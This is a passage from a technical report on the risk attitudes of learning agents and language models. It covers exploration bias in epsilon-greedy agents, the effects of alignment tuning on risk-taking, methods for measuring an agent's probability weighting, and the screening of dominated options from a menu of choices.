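A reinforcement-learning agent also decides which outcomes it will see. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied epsilon-greedy, a widely used algorithm that tracks the average reward of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest average so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. They proved that if the best actions have equal expected rewards and one of them always gives the same reward, the agent ends up choosing that one almost every time. The proof assumes that the risky rewards are symmetric and that ε falls to zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

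Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 0 and a risky lever gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent favours the risky lever whenever its total reward so far is above zero. With ε = 0.1, it then pulls that lever in 95% of rounds, so losses soon offset a lucky total. When the total is below zero, the agent pulls the risky lever in only 5% of rounds, so an unlucky total takes 19 times as long to correct.

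Every pull is fair, so the expected total stays at zero. The typical size of a total grows with the square root of the number of pulls, so positive totals are about √19, or 4.4, times as large as negative ones. Negative totals must therefore be 4.4 times as common to keep the expected total at zero. In the long run, the agent favours the risky lever only 19% of the time, and this share shrinks towards zero as ε does.

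An agent is even more likely to avoid a risky option when its prize is rare. Suppose the risky lever pays $1,000 with probability 0.01 and the safe lever always pays $5. The first risky pull will almost certainly pay nothing. The agent then pulls that lever in only 5% of rounds, so it needs 2,000 rounds on average to see a prize, compared with 100 if it pulled the lever every time.

In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the preference for low variance was weaker but still present when no good option was entirely safe. It also persisted for a long time when the risky action had the higher average reward (0.1 versus 0). Their agent explored with probability 1/t in round t, so it made only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 rounds. They are particularly concerned about lending, where an algorithm gets repayment data only on the loans it grants. If it turns down a group of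 borrowers after a few early defaults that were just bad luck, it may take a very long time to correct the mistake.

Their first correction divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action at the time. Rewards from a rarely chosen action then count for more, and the total spreads equally fast on both sides of zero. Dividing by the probability itself may seem more natural, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the average reward, but it overcorrects. In the example with ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives these results:

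| Each reward is divided by | Long-run chance that the agent favours the risky lever |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary epsilon-greedy) | 19% |
| The square root of the choice probability | 50% |
| The choice probability | 81% |

Haupt and Narayanan also found in a simulation that the unbiased version was risk-seeking. Their square-root correction needs an exploration rate that falls more slowly than 1/√t (the theorem omits the minus sign from the exponent, but a later proposition includes it), and it stopped working when they added a third, inferior action.

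The second correction, optimism, adds a bonus of ρ√(ln t / N) to each action's average, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. An action's bonus grows until the agent tries it again. This restores risk neutrality among any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. In the simulations, 2 was enough but 0.02 was not. Optimism is the more useful correction, but it works by sending the agent back to an action that went badly, which is a poor idea if the bad outcome was a serious accident.

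### Unequal learning rates

Other learning rules keep a running value v for each action and move it part of the way towards every new reward x:

v ← v + α(x − v)

The difference x − v is the surprise, and α is the learning rate. If α is small and the same for all surprises, v settles near the average reward. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) discusses a variant, proposed by Mihatsch and Neuneier in 2002, that multiplies α by 1 − κ after a good surprise and by 1 + κ after a bad one. With κ = 0.5, a bad surprise moves the value three times as far as a good surprise of the same size.

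Take an even chance of $100 or nothing. The value stops drifting when the expected upward and downward moves are equal:

0.5 × 0.5 × (100 − v) = 0.5 × 1.5 × v

The solution is v = $25. An agent with square-root utility and no probability distortion has the same certainty equivalent, but this agent's caution comes entirely from the way it learns. For a chance p of any prize, the value as a fraction of the prize is

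w(p) = p(1 − κ) / [p(1 − κ) + (1 − p)(1 + κ)]

Shen and colleagues call this fraction a subjective probability. In rank-dependent utility, it is the weight implicit in the agent's choices if utility is linear. At every probability, an agent with a positive κ underweights the prize and one with a negative κ overweights it, so neither sign of κ can produce an inverse-S curve.

The curve appears if the rule also transforms the size of each surprise. In one example, Shen and colleagues square the surprises, keep their signs and give good ones half the strength of bad ones. The table compares the resulting weights with those of the 1992 function:

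| Probability of the prize | κ = 0.5 | κ = −0.5 | Squared surprises | 1992 function, g = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 25% | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| 90% | 75% | 96.4% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

The last two columns are very close, although the learning rule contains no weighting function and the agent never receives a stated probability. A learning rule can therefore produce such weights, but this result doesn't show that the rules behind today's agents do.

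Programmers often cap large surprises to keep training stable, which can accidentally have a similar effect. Suppose the cap is $1 and the agent is learning the value, v, of a 1% chance of $1,000. Its estimate settles at about one cent instead of $10, because that is where 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 × v. The cap applies equally to good and bad surprises, but in this lottery only winning produces a surprise large enough to reach it.

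### Alignment tuning of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, for example to make it helpful and to stop it giving dangerous advice. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, investigated whether this changes the model's attitude to risk. They gave 50 models five tasks, repeating each question 100 times, and found a wide range of attitudes. Models with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, but the safety ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the models' ranking on a risk questionnaire and 8% on an investment task.

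To test for a causal effect, they fine-tuned five of the models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The largest change was in Mistral 7B, which had started with the lowest ethics scores. Before tuning, it picked the approved answer about half the time; afterwards, it did so at least 95% of the time. Its average answers to the risk tasks changed as follows:

| Task | Before tuning | After tuning |
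|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount out of $10 placed on a risky bet | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six lotteries, from 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Share put in a stock index fund instead of Treasury bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in the ethics score reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%. The regression uses 500 answers from each tuned model, but the slope depends on only five tunings, so the estimate is less certain than it looks. Mistral changed a lot, while GPT-4o, which already scored above 90%, hardly changed in either ethics or risk-taking.

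The tuning may also have changed more than Mistral's taste for risk. The original model bet an average of $8.16 when told to be risk loving, $7.16 when told to be risk neutral and $1.78 when told to be risk averse. The fully tuned model bet nothing in all three cases. The researchers interpret this as risk aversion that prompts cannot override, but a model that has become worse at following instructions would produce the same result. Comparing each model with its untuned version cannot separate the two explanations. It would help to also compare it with a copy tuned on a similar number of short answers about an unrelated subject.

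The bet offers a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake, but it is ambiguous whether the winnings include the stake. If they don't, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and an agent that bets nothing is risk averse. If they do, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and even a risk-neutral agent should refuse. Tuning could change which interpretation a language model adopts.

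Another experiment suggests that tuning changed the models' beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues asked the Mistral models to judge from companies' earnings calls whether each firm planned to raise or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average forecast fell from 0.124 before tuning to 0.001 after tuning on all three kinds of answer. The question was about the firm's plans and involved no gamble, so the forecast could have fallen without a change in risk attitude.

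The tuning study shows that a small amount of tuning for another purpose can greatly change a language model's choices under risk. It is less clear whether commercial alignment training generally makes models cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer language models were closer to risk neutrality than older ones, although Claude Opus 5 was a cautious exception. The tuning study provides little evidence about rare events, because the lowest probability stated in any of its tasks was 33%.

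### Measuring agents that cannot read

An agent without language can reveal its risk attitude through repeated choices. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) used a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent discovers the payoffs of two levers, or arms, by pulling them. One arm gave a fixed payoff, and the other gave a random payoff with a standard deviation of 0.71. In a form of meta-training, the researchers trained agents with a memory on many 20-round games, each with new payoffs, so that the agents learned how to explore within a game.

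They then tested each agent on a grid of fixed payoffs for the sure arm and mean payoffs for the risky arm, with 30 runs per combination. They recorded how often the agent took the sure arm in the last round, which is the best round to use because exploration has no further value. The combinations at which the agent takes each arm half the time form its indifference line. For a risk-neutral agent, this is the diagonal, where the fixed payoff equals the risky arm's mean. An agent that is indifferent between a sure 0.75 and a risky mean of 1 is willing to give up 0.25 in expected payoff to avoid the risk.

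The researchers trained five agents to have different risk attitudes, and the agents' indifference lines mostly moved in the intended direction. The agent meant to be risk neutral came out slightly risk averse. This is unexpected because, as Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, standard meta-training rewards only the average return, so an agent that learned perfectly would be risk neutral. Delétang and colleagues believe that noisy exploration during training caused the extra caution, which would make it another risk attitude that nobody specified, but they did not test this explanation.

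An indifference line also has limits as a summary. The risk-averse agents chose almost at random over a large part of the grid, where their choices seemed to depend only on the risky arm. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. With 30 runs, the choice share in a single cell near the line has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so locating the line precisely requires many neighbouring cells.

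Caution about the estimates can also shift the line, even if the agent doesn't dislike variance. In training, the mean payoffs of the risky arms were drawn at random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After one pull that pays 2, an agent that combines this payoff correctly with its training should expect only 1.33 from the next pull. It would then prefer a sure 1.5 to that arm, even if the arm's true mean were 2, because it has seen only one pull.

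Measuring the weight of a rare event requires a different risky arm that pays a fixed prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. The researcher varies p and the sure payoff, and the indifference line gives a certainty equivalent for each p. Twenty rounds would be far too few for p = 0.001. Utility curvature could still confound the measurement, but linear utility is a more reasonable starting assumption here than for money because training maximises reward.

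A researcher who controls the environment can replace much of the grid with a well-chosen question. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) extends it to risk attitudes by letting the researcher set the probabilities of the outcomes before each choice. The agents it considers give extra weight to their worst outcomes. For example, an agent that cares only about the average of its worst 20% of outcomes weights a 1% chance of the worst outcome at 5%.

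Suppose that the researcher does not know whether an agent averages its worst 20% or its worst 50%, and offers these two actions:

| | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1: 30% chance of a cost of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Action 2: 12% chance of a cost of 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The first agent takes action 1 and the second takes action 2, so a single choice is enough to tell them apart. The question needs at least three cost levels (here 0, 0.5 and 1), because with only two, both agents would minimise the chance of the higher cost.

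Cheng and colleagues start with a list of candidate risk attitudes. The worse an agent's choice is by a candidate's standards, the more credibility that candidate loses. They then pick a new environment in which the leading candidates disagree strongly. In simulations with 36 candidates, it took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the agent's risk attitude using random environments, and was much faster using environments designed this way.

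These simulated agents always chose optimally and knew the probabilities. When the true attitude was missing from the list, the designed questions led the procedure to select the closest candidate and treat it as the true one. This matters for learned agents because the method assumes that weights never fall as outcomes get worse. An agent that overweights an unlikely large gain violates that assumption, so the method could identify its attitude only if the list were expanded to include such attitudes.

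### Separating wrong beliefs from distorted weights

An agent that thinks an event has probability q will choose as if the event's weight were w(q). An observer who knows only the true probability p can therefore mistake a wrong belief for a distorted weight. Suppose the true chance of winning $1,000 is 1%. One agent believes the chance is 5.5% and gives it a weight of 5.5%, while another believes it is 1% but also gives it a weight of 5.5%. With linear utility, both value the bet at $55.

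A comparison with known odds can separate an agent's belief about how likely an event is from the weighting w it applies to that probability. The researcher offers the agent a choice between $1,000 if the event occurs and $1,000 if a draw from 1,000 numbered balls produces one of the first n, and varies n until the agent is indifferent. Because the prizes are identical, utility cancels out. If the agent applies the same w to both bets, the weighting also cancels out, and n/1,000 is the probability the agent assigns to the event. The researcher then measures the certainty equivalent of a known 1% chance of the same prize.

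| | Wrong belief | Distorted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as $1,000 if the event occurs | $55 | $55 |
| Known chance as good as the event | 5.5% | 1% |
| Sure amount as good as a known 1% chance of $1,000 | $10 | $55 |

The test can fail if the agent treats unknown odds differently from known ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues distinguish this sensitivity to ambiguity from sensitivity to risk, and note that people often prefer known odds in ways that no single belief can explain. A second comparison, using a bet that the event will not occur, checks for this. The two matching chances should add up to 100%. If they are 0.5% and 97%, the missing 2.5 points suggest that the agent dislikes unknown odds, and neither number accurately measures its belief.

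A language model can read about the numbered balls, but a reinforcement-learning policy needs a substitute, such as a signal that was followed by a prize in exactly 1% of many thousands of training rounds. The researcher should show the agent the outcomes of both arms in every round, so that it still learns about an arm it avoids.

Showing both outcomes can also help show where an agent's risk aversion comes from. An epsilon-greedy agent loses its preference for the safe lever, because the total for the risky lever now changes equally fast whether it is above or below zero. An agent with κ = 0.5 will still value an even chance of $100 at about $25 after a million outcomes.

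## Removing dominated options from a single choice

A principal who cannot change how an agent weights probabilities may still control which options it is offered. Dominance screening removes dominated options from the menu before the agent or a valuation rule chooses, and it requires no estimate of the agent's utility or weights. If it removes only first-order dominated options, it also requires almost no view about the right attitude to risk, because anyone who prefers more to less would reject those options.

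### The screening procedure

Suppose that a menu has three options. A is a 10% chance of $100, and B is a 5% chance of $99 plus a 5% chance of $98. Both pay nothing otherwise. C is $22 for certain. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Merge equal outcomes.** If an option lists a 5% chance of $100 twice, replace the two entries with a single 10% chance.
2. **Sort.** List every outcome that appears anywhere on the menu, from highest to lowest.
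3. **Accumulate.** For each option, add up the probability of getting each listed outcome or better.
4. **Compare.** One option dominates another if its cumulative probability is at least as high at every level and higher at some level.
5. **Delete.** Remove every option that another option dominates.

These are the cumulative probabilities for the example:

| Chance of at least | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
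| $100 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| $99 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| $98 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| $22 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| $0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A's figures are never below B's and are higher in the first two rows, so the procedure deletes B. A and C stay because A is more likely than C to pay at least $98, and C is more likely than A to pay at least $22.

The order of deletion doesn't affect which options remain. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X also dominates Z, so Z is still removed even if Y is deleted first. At least one option always remains, and two options with identical figures both stay unless another option dominates them. Checking 100 options with 50 outcome levels takes only 4,950 comparisons of 50 pairs of numbers. Ordinary software can do this outside the agent, provided that somebody has listed the options, outcomes and probabilities.

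### Why the 1979 theory needed a screen

Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory applied the weighting function to each outcome's probability separately. They drew that function without giving a formula, but the 1992 formula shows the difficulty. With g = 0.61 and linear utility, the values of A and B are

A: w(0.10) × 100 = 0.1863 × 100 = $18.63

B: w(0.05) × 99 + w(0.05) × 98 = 0.1316 × 197 = $25.93

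The agent prefers B, although A dominates it, because two separate 5% chances weigh more than a single 10% chance.

A different curve would not solve the problem. If w(p) = p², splitting a probability into parts lowers its total weight instead of raising it. A 5% chance of $102 plus a 5% chance of $101 is then worth 51 cents, while a 10% chance of $100 is worth $1, even though the first gamble dominates the second. To avoid both errors, w(p + q) must always equal w(p) + w(q). The only increasing function that satisfies this and gives certainty a weight of 1 is w(p) = p. An agent that weights each probability separately and distorts any of them must therefore violate first-order dominance in some choices.

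Kahneman and Tversky left this problem to the editing stage, where people combine identical outcomes and discard any option they recognise as dominated. Someone who fails to notice that A dominates B will evaluate both and take B. The five-step procedure never misses a dominated option, but the agent's choices can still be inconsistent.

### The cycle that screening leaves

Give the agent the options two at a time, with the screen in place:

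- From B and C, the agent takes B, which it values at $25.93 against $22.
- From C and A, it takes C, which it values at $22 against $18.63.
- From A and B, it takes A, because the screen has deleted B.

With the screen, the agent chooses B over C, C over A, and A over B. Replacing C with any sure amount between $18.63 and $25.93 would produce the same cycle. Without the screen, the agent consistently ranked B first, C second and A last, so screening removed a dominance violation but made the agent's choices intransitive.

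A trader could exploit this if the agent considers each trade separately. The agent will trade C and $3 for B. It will then swap B for A at no charge, since A dominates B, and pay another $3 to exchange A for C. It ends up with C again and $6 less.

The cycle also makes the agent's choice depend on which other options are available. From {B, C} the agent chooses B. If somebody adds A, the screen deletes B, and the agent compares A with C and chooses C. Language models can behave this way without a screen. Buchanan and Foster found that an inferior third option shifted the odds between the other two. Whoever sets the options can steer such an agent by adding ones it will never choose.

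Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1979 that their theory allowed indirect violations of dominance of this kind. This is reasonable for a theory meant to describe people, whose choices sometimes form cycles. Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, called the cycle an "undesirable result" and changed how options are valued instead of removing options from the menu. Anticipated utility was his name for rank-dependent utility. Under his rule B is worth $18.39, just below A's $18.63, so the agent ranks C first, A second and B last, whether or not dominated options are screened out. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, later settled some questions about his mathematics with a minor change to his axioms. By then Tversky and Kahneman had dropped the formal editing stage from their theory.

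Quiggin's repair removes the dominance violation without creating a cycle, so it is better when the principal can control how the agent values options. A principal who can only filter the menu has to accept that screening an agent with separate weights will make some of its choices inconsistent.

### Why first-order screening leaves the weights free

Many agents may not need the repair, since every rank-dependent agent with an increasing w already respects first-order dominance. The proof is short. List all the outcomes of two lotteries from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let G(x) be a lottery's probability of paying at least x. The decision weight of xᵢ is then w(G(xᵢ)) − w(G(xᵢ₊₁)). Collecting the terms that contain the same value of w gives another way to write the total, which appears in Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*:

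V = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] × w(G(x₂)) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] × w(G(xₙ))

The agent starts with the full utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the weight it gives to the probability of doing at least that well.

Suppose A dominates B. By definition, A's G is at least as high as B's at every outcome and higher at some outcome. Because w is increasing, the same is true of w(G). The utility steps are positive and identical for the two lotteries, so no term is smaller for A than for B, and at least one is larger. A's total is therefore higher for any increasing w.

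In the example, the step from $0 to $98 contributes 98 × 0.186 to the value of each lottery. The step from $98 to $99 adds 0.186 for A and 0.132 for B, and the step from $99 to $100 adds 0.186 for A and nothing for B. These last two steps account for the whole difference of 24 cents. The same argument applies to gains and losses separately, so cumulative prospect theory also respects first-order dominance.

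A first-order screen does not constrain the risk weighting of a rank-dependent agent, because it deletes only options that the agent would have rejected anyway. For example, if w(p) = p^0.1, a 1% chance gets a weight of 63%, and an agent with linear utility will turn down a sure $600 for a 1% chance of $1,000. The screen keeps both options because neither dominates the other.

Screening still helps such agents in two situations. The first is when w is flat over some range. An agent that treats every chance below 0.1% as zero is indifferent between a 2-in-10,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same prize, so it may pick either. Screening ensures that it gets the better one. The second is when choices are noisy. Under the softmax rule with s = $1, an agent that values A at $18.63 and B at $18.39 takes B 44% of the time. Screening eliminates this error, although the error costs only 15 cents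 on average here.

### What second-order screening rules out

A stricter screen also deletes second-order dominated options. A lottery's average shortfall at a threshold is the amount by which it falls below that threshold, counting zero when it does not, averaged over its outcomes. One option second-order dominates another if its average shortfall is no larger at every threshold and smaller at some threshold. If both lotteries have finitely many outcomes, only the thresholds equal to either one's outcomes need checking.

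Suppose an agent can choose between a sure $10 and a 1% chance of $1,000. At a threshold of $10, the sure amount has no shortfall and the lottery has an average shortfall of $9.90. At $1,000, both have an average shortfall of $990. The sure $10 dominates, so the screen removes the lottery, even though an agent with g = 0.61 and linear utility values it at $55.

Only some rank-dependent agents agree with all such deletions. Chew, Karni and Safra identified them in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities* (1987), for valuations that satisfy a smoothness condition. As Chateauneuf and colleagues state the result, an agent is averse to every mean-preserving spread if and only if u is concave and w is convex. A mean-preserving spread moves some probability towards better outcomes and some towards worse ones without changing the average. Second-order dominance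 involves only these spreads and first-order differences, and every increasing w respects first-order differences.

A small example shows why w must be convex. Take a lottery that pays some amount m with probability 2q and something better with probability r. Spread the middle outcome so that half of the 2q pays m + d and the other half pays m − d. If d is small, the ranking of the outcomes does not change and utility is nearly linear over the range, so the value of the lottery rises in proportion to

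[w(r + q) − w(r)] − [w(r + 2q) − w(r + q)]

For an agent to dislike every spread, this difference must never be positive. Each equal step in probability must therefore add at least as much weight as the step below it, which means the weighting function must be convex. The agent with g = 0.61 fails this condition at r = 0 and q = 0.01, where it values a 2% chance of $500 at $41 and a 1% chance of $1,000 at $55.

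Utility must be concave for a similar reason. Suppose a lottery has two outcomes adjacent in rank, each with a tiny probability q, and we lower the worse outcome by d and raise the better one by d. The two have almost the same decision weight, so the agent dislikes the change only if the utility gained on the better outcome is no larger than the utility lost on the worse one. Conversely, if u is concave and w is convex, no such change can raise the value of the lottery, and a series of these changes can produce any mean-preserving spread of a lottery with finitely many outcomes.

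The 1987 paper also shows that one rank-dependent agent is more risk averse than another if and only if its u is a concave transformation of the other's u and its w is a convex transformation of the other's w. Wakker and Yang (2019) introduced a technique that they say generalises virtually all existing theorems about convex and concave utility and weighting functions, including those for ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities.

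### Long shots and disasters

A convex w with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1 never rises above the line w(p) = p. An agent that respects second-order dominance therefore gives a 1% chance of the best outcome a weight of at most 1%. This excludes the inverse-S curve and any other overweighting of small chances of the best outcome.

The worst outcome is different. Its decision weight is 1 − w(1 − p), which must be at least p but has no upper limit short of 1. The functions w(p) = p^k are all convex when k is 1 or more. With linear utility, they give these results:

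| k | Weight of a 1% chance of the best outcome | Weight of a 1% chance of the worst outcome | Most the agent would pay to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% | $19,900 |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 9.6% | $95,600 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 63% | $634,000 |

A second-order screen removes only options that all four agents would reject anyway. A principal who fears rare disasters may welcome the second agent and perhaps the third, but the fourth would spend $634,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, and second-order screening cannot prevent this.

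Limiting the slope of the weighting function w would cap each outcome's decision weight relative to its probability. A convex w is steepest at its right-hand end, so if its slope there is at most c, no outcome gets a decision weight of more than c times its probability. The learning rule in which bad surprises count three times as much as good ones (κ = 0.5) meets this condition with c = 3. Its weighting function is convex and gives a 1% chance of the worst outcome a weight of 2.9%. Filtering the menu cannot impose such a limit, because the limit applies to how the agent values options.

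For an agent whose w is not convex, second-order screening brings back the cycle. Consider the agent with g = 0.61 and linear utility, and let D be a 10% chance of $120 with a loss of $1 otherwise. If the agent applies the same w to gains and losses, it values D at $21.54. It takes a 1% chance of $1,000 over D, and D over a sure $10. Neither pair involves dominance, because D has a higher average than the other two options but is the only one that can lose money. The screen, however, makes the agent take the sure $10 over the 1% chance of $1,000, which completes the cycle. A rank-dependent rule prevents cycles under first-order screening, but under second-order screening it does so only if it respects second-order dominance.

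Second-order deletions are also more open to dispute. A traveller who needs $1,000 for a flight home tonight has a good reason to prefer a 1% chance of $1,000 to a sure $10. The traveller's utility function is not concave, and the screen would delete the gamble, which serves them best. A principal should use this screen only if it wants the agent to be risk-averse.

Chateauneuf and colleagues study a milder requirement, aversion to monotone spreads, which allows some non-concave utility. A monotone spread adds to each outcome an amount that averages zero and never falls as the original outcome rises, so the gap between any better and worse outcome stays the same or grows. Taking $10 from the worse outcome of a coin flip and adding $10 to the better one is a monotone spread. Splitting a middle outcome in two usually is not, because one half moves closer to the outcome above it.

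To characterise the agents that dislike every monotone spread, they compare two numbers. The index of pessimism measures how far the agent exaggerates the odds against winning:

[(1 − w(p)) / w(p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p]

The index of pessimism is the lowest value of this ratio over all probabilities. The index of greediness is the largest ratio of the utility function's slope at one outcome to its slope at a lower outcome, and it equals 1 when utility is concave. An agent dislikes every monotone spread if and only if its index of pessimism is at least as high as its index of greediness.

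The agent with κ = 0.5 has an index of pessimism of 3, because it triples the odds against winning at every probability. It would dislike monotone spreads even if an extra dollar gave it up to three times as much utility at high outcomes as at low ones. An agent with concave utility dislikes monotone spreads if and only if w(p) never exceeds p. A screen that deleted only monotone spreads would therefore suit more agents than a full second-order screen, but agents that overweight long shots would still prefer some of the options it deleted.

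### Dominance violations in practice

If people were rank-dependent agents with a little noise, they would choose a dominated option less than half the time. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised lotteries on which they do worse. His recipe starts with a simple lottery, here a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Raising part of the lower prize slightly gives a better lottery, and lowering part of the higher prize slightly gives a worse one:

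| | Outcomes | Each probability weighted separately | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 90% of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 | $71.75 | $71.95 |
| Worse lottery | 85% of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 | $76.84 | $71.44 |

The values again use g = 0.61 and linear utility. The better lottery dominates, but it lists one attractive prize and two poor ones, while the worse lottery lists two attractive prizes and one poor one. Most of the students Birnbaum and his colleagues tested chose the worse lottery. No increasing w can produce that preference under the rank-dependent rule. The softmax rule cannot explain it either, because its noise can raise the worse lottery's share of choices towards half but never above it.

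The same people chose the better lottery much more often when the experimenters split both lotteries into matching pieces. The better lottery became an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. The worse one became an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90, a 5% chance of $12 and another 5% chance of $12. Each piece of the better lottery is then at least as good as the matching piece of the worse one. This result supports Kahneman and Tversky's view that people discard dominated options when the dominance is easy to see. It also counts against the claim that a rank-dependent rule makes the editing stage unnecessary, at least for describing how people choose.

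Regret can also produce dominance violations. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s, an agent compares each outcome with what the other option would have paid in the same event, and large differences matter disproportionately. Suppose that three events are equally likely:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1 | $101 | $201 |
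| Y | $200 | $0 | $100 |

X first-order dominates Y because, when each option's payments are ranked by size, X's are each $1 higher. But Y pays $199 more in the first event, while X pays only $101 more in each of the other two. If the agent squares these differences and adds them up for each option, Y's advantage is 39,601 and X's is 20,402, so it chooses Y. It does so even though it has no distorted probability weights. The screen deletes Y, which is right for a principal who cares only about the chance of each amount.

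Flexible models that predict human choices may reproduce these violations or add their own, unless their designers build dominance in. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, describe a way to examine what such a model has learned. They trained a neural network on human choices from nearly 10,000 lottery menus, and it predicted choices on new menus better than the known theories. They then searched for sets of menus on which expected utility theory could not match the network's predictions. One part of their program proposes menus, another fits a utility function to the predicted choices, and the menus that still fit badly are candidate anomalies.

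The search rediscovered the Allais paradox and found patterns the researchers had not seen in earlier work. When new participants chose from the generated menus with real incentives, they violated expected utility theory about as often as people do in the Allais paradox. Choices can violate expected utility theory without violating dominance, because rank-dependent utility accounts for the Allais paradox while respecting first-order dominance. The same method could look for dominance violations directly if the second part of the program fit any valuation that never prefers a dominated option. A single menu would then be an anomaly if the network predicted that most people would choose the dominated option.

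Mullainathan and Rambachan were right to collect new choices after the search, because a search for extreme predictions will also find menus where the network mispredicts people's choices. With a learned agent, a researcher can skip the fitted network and test the candidate menus on the agent directly.

Birnbaum's recipe would make a good test for language models. It can generate thousands of pairs with unfamiliar numbers, so a model cannot rely on recall. The researcher should present each pair in both the merged and the split form. An agent that calculates expected values will pass, because the better lottery above averages $87.70 and the worse one $87.30. An agent that fails only on the merged form is responding to the layout of the outcomes, so no single w describes it well. The pairs should also include chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, since an agent that handles 5% correctly may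 still neglect these.

### When the probabilities are estimates

The screen treats its probabilities as exact, so small errors in them can make it delete the wrong option. Suppose a principal has tried two procedures 1,000 times each, and they differ only in how often they cause an accident. The procedure with fewer recorded accidents dominates the other on the estimated probabilities, however small the difference. If the true accident rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the more dangerous procedure will have the better record about 18% of the time, and the screen will delete the safer one.

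A valuation rule that used the same records would make the same mistake, but deletion is worse because it also stops an agent from acting on any other evidence it has about the procedures. And if nobody uses the deleted procedure again, no further data will correct the error, just as an epsilon-greedy agent learns little about a lever it avoids.

Second-order screening is especially unreliable when two options have nearly the same average. A sure $10 dominates a chance p of $1,000 only if p is at most 1%. Ten wins in 1,000 trials give an estimate of 1% for p, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The gamble's true average could easily be $7 or $13, and deleting it is justified only if the average is $10 or less.

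A more cautious screen would delete an option only if, at every outcome level, a rival's lowest plausible cumulative probability is at least as high as the option's highest. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is still about 0.3%, so the screen would not delete an option with one accident because of a rival with none. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an accident. The screen will also keep many options that really are dominated, particularly when there are many outcome levels, because one doubtful level is enough to prevent a deletion.

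Errors matter less when they affect both options equally. If one machine stops when a single valve fails and another stops when either of two such valves fails, the first is less likely to stop whatever the valves' failure rate, so the principal can rank the machines without a good estimate of that rate. Comparing separate intervals for each machine's probability of stopping would miss this, because the intervals may be wide and overlap even though the ordering is certain.

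Some options can be compared without knowing any probabilities. If one insurance policy has a lower premium and better cover than another, its holder is better off with or without a claim. One option dominates another state by state if it pays at least as much in every event and more in some event with a positive probability. This implies first-order dominance whatever the probabilities are, as long as the choice does not affect them. The state-by-state test deletes fewer options than a first-order screen and would leave both X and Y in the regret example. But when an event has been observed too few times to estimate its probability, this may be the only test a principal can trust for deleting options.

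## Applying dominance to many choices and to background risk

An agent can avoid every dominated option on every menu and still end up with a dominated total. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1981 with two choices on one page. People chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Neither choice contains a dominated option. But 73% of the participants took the sure gain together with the risky loss, and 60% made the equivalent choices in a version with small real stakes. These are the totals:

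| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +$240 | −$760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +$250 | −$750 |

The unpopular pair is the popular pair plus $10 for certain. A screen can detect this only when it is applied to the totals rather than to one menu at a time.

### Choices made one at a time

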